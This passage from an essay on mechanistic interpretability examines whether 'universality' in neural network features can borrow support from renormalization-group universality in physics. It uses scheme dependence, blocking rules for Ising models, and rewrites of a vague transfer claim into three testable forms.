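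The word "feature" is a second source of confusion. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that it sometimes refers to a component of the network, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes to a property of the input, such as a curve. Philosophers call the component the vehicle of a representation and the property its content. Two networks can represent the same content with different vehicles, for example if one has a single unit for curves and the other spreads curves over fifty units. A similarity score doesn't directly test whether two networks share content or vehicles, because it summarises how a whole layer arranges its inputs.

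Still, the inference is nearly right for some purposes. Layers with identical kernels differ only by a rotation, which hardly matters for reading a property such as toxicity from a model's activations. Nielsen and Marconato say identifiability theory suggests that similarity measures should ignore any transformation that leaves a model's output distribution unchanged. But a researcher who wants to know which parts the network uses needs to intervene on them.

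Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has one true decomposition into parts. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and the best one may depend on the aim. On this view, whether two networks have the same features depends partly on the purpose of the comparison.

### Does universality depend on the observer?

Some people hope that all sufficiently capable systems will arrive at the same concepts because the world itself has a natural structure. Universality in physics seems to encourage this, since very different materials share one large-scale description. Critics of the idea have argued that the renormalization group actually counts against it:

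1. To coarse-grain a system, a physicist must choose how to form blocks, where to cut off the fine detail and which couplings to neglect.
2. Different choices give different flows.
3. Which perturbations are relevant depends on the fixed point, and therefore on these choices.
4. So universality holds across different materials but not across different coarse-grainings.
5. So universality in physics gives no support to representations that are independent of the observer.

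Step 2 is correct, but step 3 doesn't follow from it. *Scheme Dependence of the Wilsonian Effective Action and Sharp Cutoff Limit*, by Sumi, Souma and colleagues, shows that changing the cutoff function, which determines how sharply the calculation separates short waves from long ones, amounts to changing coordinates on the space of theories. This moves the fixed point and the paths that lead to it, but the critical exponents stay the same.

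The recursion K′ = ½ ln cosh 4K shows why. Its fixed point is at K = 0.305, where its slope is 1.68. If we describe the magnet with u = K² instead, the fixed point moves to u = 0.093. By the chain rule, the slope in u is the slope in K multiplied by 2K′ and divided by 2K. These factors are equal at the fixed point, where K′ = K, so the slope is still 1.68 and the exponent is the same.

*Essential renormalisation group* (2021) distinguishes physical perturbations, whose exponents don't depend on the scheme, from redundant ones, which change only how the variables describe the system and whose exponents depend entirely on the scheme. According to *Data Field Theory* (2026), the critical exponents are scheme-independent only "when computed to all orders", so the scheme can matter in approximate calculations. In *Scheme Independence and the Exact Renormalization Group*, Ball, Haagensen and colleagues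 calculated exponents for a three-dimensional theory with up–down symmetry and found that they did not depend on the cutoff at the first order of approximation but did at the second.

Changing the blocking rule is a bigger step than changing coordinates. *Faithfulness of Real-Space Renormalization Group Maps* (Akamatsu and Kawashima, 2024) compared rules that each replace a block of four spins with one, using simulated critical magnets of up to 4,096 by 4,096 spins. Under the majority rule, the correlations between spins settled on a stable curve, and the estimated exponents moved towards the exact values as the blocked lattice grew, though the energy exponent did so slowly.

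Decimation, which always keeps the spin in one chosen corner, behaved differently. For the two-dimensional Ising model, each round multiplies the correlation at a given distance by 0.84, so 18 percent remains after ten rounds and the correlation eventually tends to zero. *The Renormalization-Group peculiarities of Griffiths and Pearce* likewise notes that repeating decimation indefinitely produces no critical fixed point. The recursion worked by hand above has one only because moving the bonds is an approximation.

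Akamatsu and Kawashima also tried weighted votes. For blocks of four, a rule failed when one spin's vote weighed at least as much as the other three together. Rules that chose the new spin at random, with probabilities given by the votes, all failed. Such a rule sometimes picks the one flipped spin in an otherwise uniform block, which turns a tiny fluctuation into a large one.

These results contradict the simplest reading of step 4. Several different rules led to the same exponents, and the rules that failed lost the critical behaviour rather than producing a different kind. But Akamatsu and Kawashima suspect that the curve a successful rule settles on depends on the rule, and that some rules with a non-trivial fixed point give the wrong exponents.

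Physicists judge a scheme by whether it gives the accepted answer, so the critics could reply that "valid schemes agree" is circular. For example, Efrati, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Real Space Renormalization in Statistical Mechanics*, compared two families of methods by how well they recover known exponents, and found that the newer one did poorly on the magnetic exponents. The practice isn't circular, because the known values have other sources. Experimenters measure exponents in fluids without using any such scheme, and the two-dimensional Ising model has an exact solution. Neural network researchers have no such independent values for judging a coarse-graining.

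The critics' conclusion about representations still holds, but for a different reason. The quantities that valid schemes agree on describe how things scale. A representation is more like a choice of variables, and physicists who use different blocking rules get the same ν from different block variables and fixed points. Greenspan and colleagues describe an example in the critical Ising model, which has an equivalent description in terms of fermions, a type of quantum particle. A natural smoothing rule that is local in the fermion description is non-local when translated back into spins, although the universality class is the same.

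Universality therefore supports the idea that observers with different concepts can agree on certain quantities. The idea that they will also share concepts needs another argument, such as an identifiability theorem. The critics' better argument doesn't involve physics. Current networks learn from data that people chose to record, mostly with instruments suited to human senses, so the networks may agree because of that common source.

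### When loose usage does no harm

Some loose use of the word "universality" is worth allowing, because an analogy with physics can suggest experiments that researchers might not otherwise think of. Greenspan and colleagues suggest testing separation of scales by perturbing only the supposedly irrelevant directions in a network, and checking whether the ranking of features changes smoothly or abruptly as the scale varies. Both experiments would be informative even if networks turned out to have no fixed points, and the analogy is useful here because it leads to measurements that could count against it.

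Mathematicians have also broadened the word, as Deift's remark about physicists' narrower usage shows, without obvious harm. But their results on random matrices were stated as theorems that specify the matrices, the quantity and the limit, so a reader who misunderstood "universal" could check the theorem. Claims about features are rarely stated that precisely, so readers depend much more on the word itself.

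Context also usually settles the meaning. For example, readers won't take the "universal" in "universal Turing machine" to mean that the machine has critical exponents. Context helps less in deep learning, where theorists of wide networks, statisticians who study Gaussian data and interpretability researchers all use the word about the same systems. Even within interpretability, two reviews define "strong universality" differently.

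A simple check is to replace "universal" with its definition each time it appears. If the argument still works, the loose usage was harmless. All five inferences above fail this check.

### Rewriting a vague sentence

Consider the sentence "Universality suggests that findings will transfer." It doesn't specify what the networks share, which findings should transfer or to which models.

Suppose researchers have found a direction in layer 10 of language model A, and removing it makes the model forget to close quotation marks. The sentence could then mean any of three things:

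1. **The same feature recurs.** *At least nine of ten models with A's design and training text, but different seeds, have a direction whose activations correlate with those of A's direction at 0.8 or more. Removing it does at least half as much damage as in A.* To test this, researchers would choose the matching directions using one set of texts and measure the damage on another, with random directions removed for comparison. Two failures among the ten models would refute the claim.

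2. **The models form a universality class.** *In two named designs, the damage from removing the most important direction falls as a power of model size, with the same exponent in both.* Researchers would fit the exponent on small models and publish a forecast before training larger ones. If the error rate after removal is 40 percent at 10 million parameters, 20 percent at 100 million and 10 percent at a billion, they should forecast 5 percent at 10 billion. The second design might start at 60 percent, but its rate should also halve with each tenfold increase. If it doesn't, the claim is false.

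3. **The same method works.** *In every model on a given list, the search that found A's direction will find some direction with the same effect.* This has the form of a capacity claim, because the direction can be different in each model. The test is to run the search unchanged on models that someone else has picked. Researchers should also run it on a meaningless target, such as a random selection of tokens. If it succeeds there as well, it is flexible enough to find a "feature" for anything.

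The third claim can be true when the first is false. Chughtai and colleagues could analyze all their group-composition networks in the same way, even though the networks used different representations. A company needs only the third claim if it reruns the search on each new model, but it needs the first if it wants to reuse a monitor built on A's direction.
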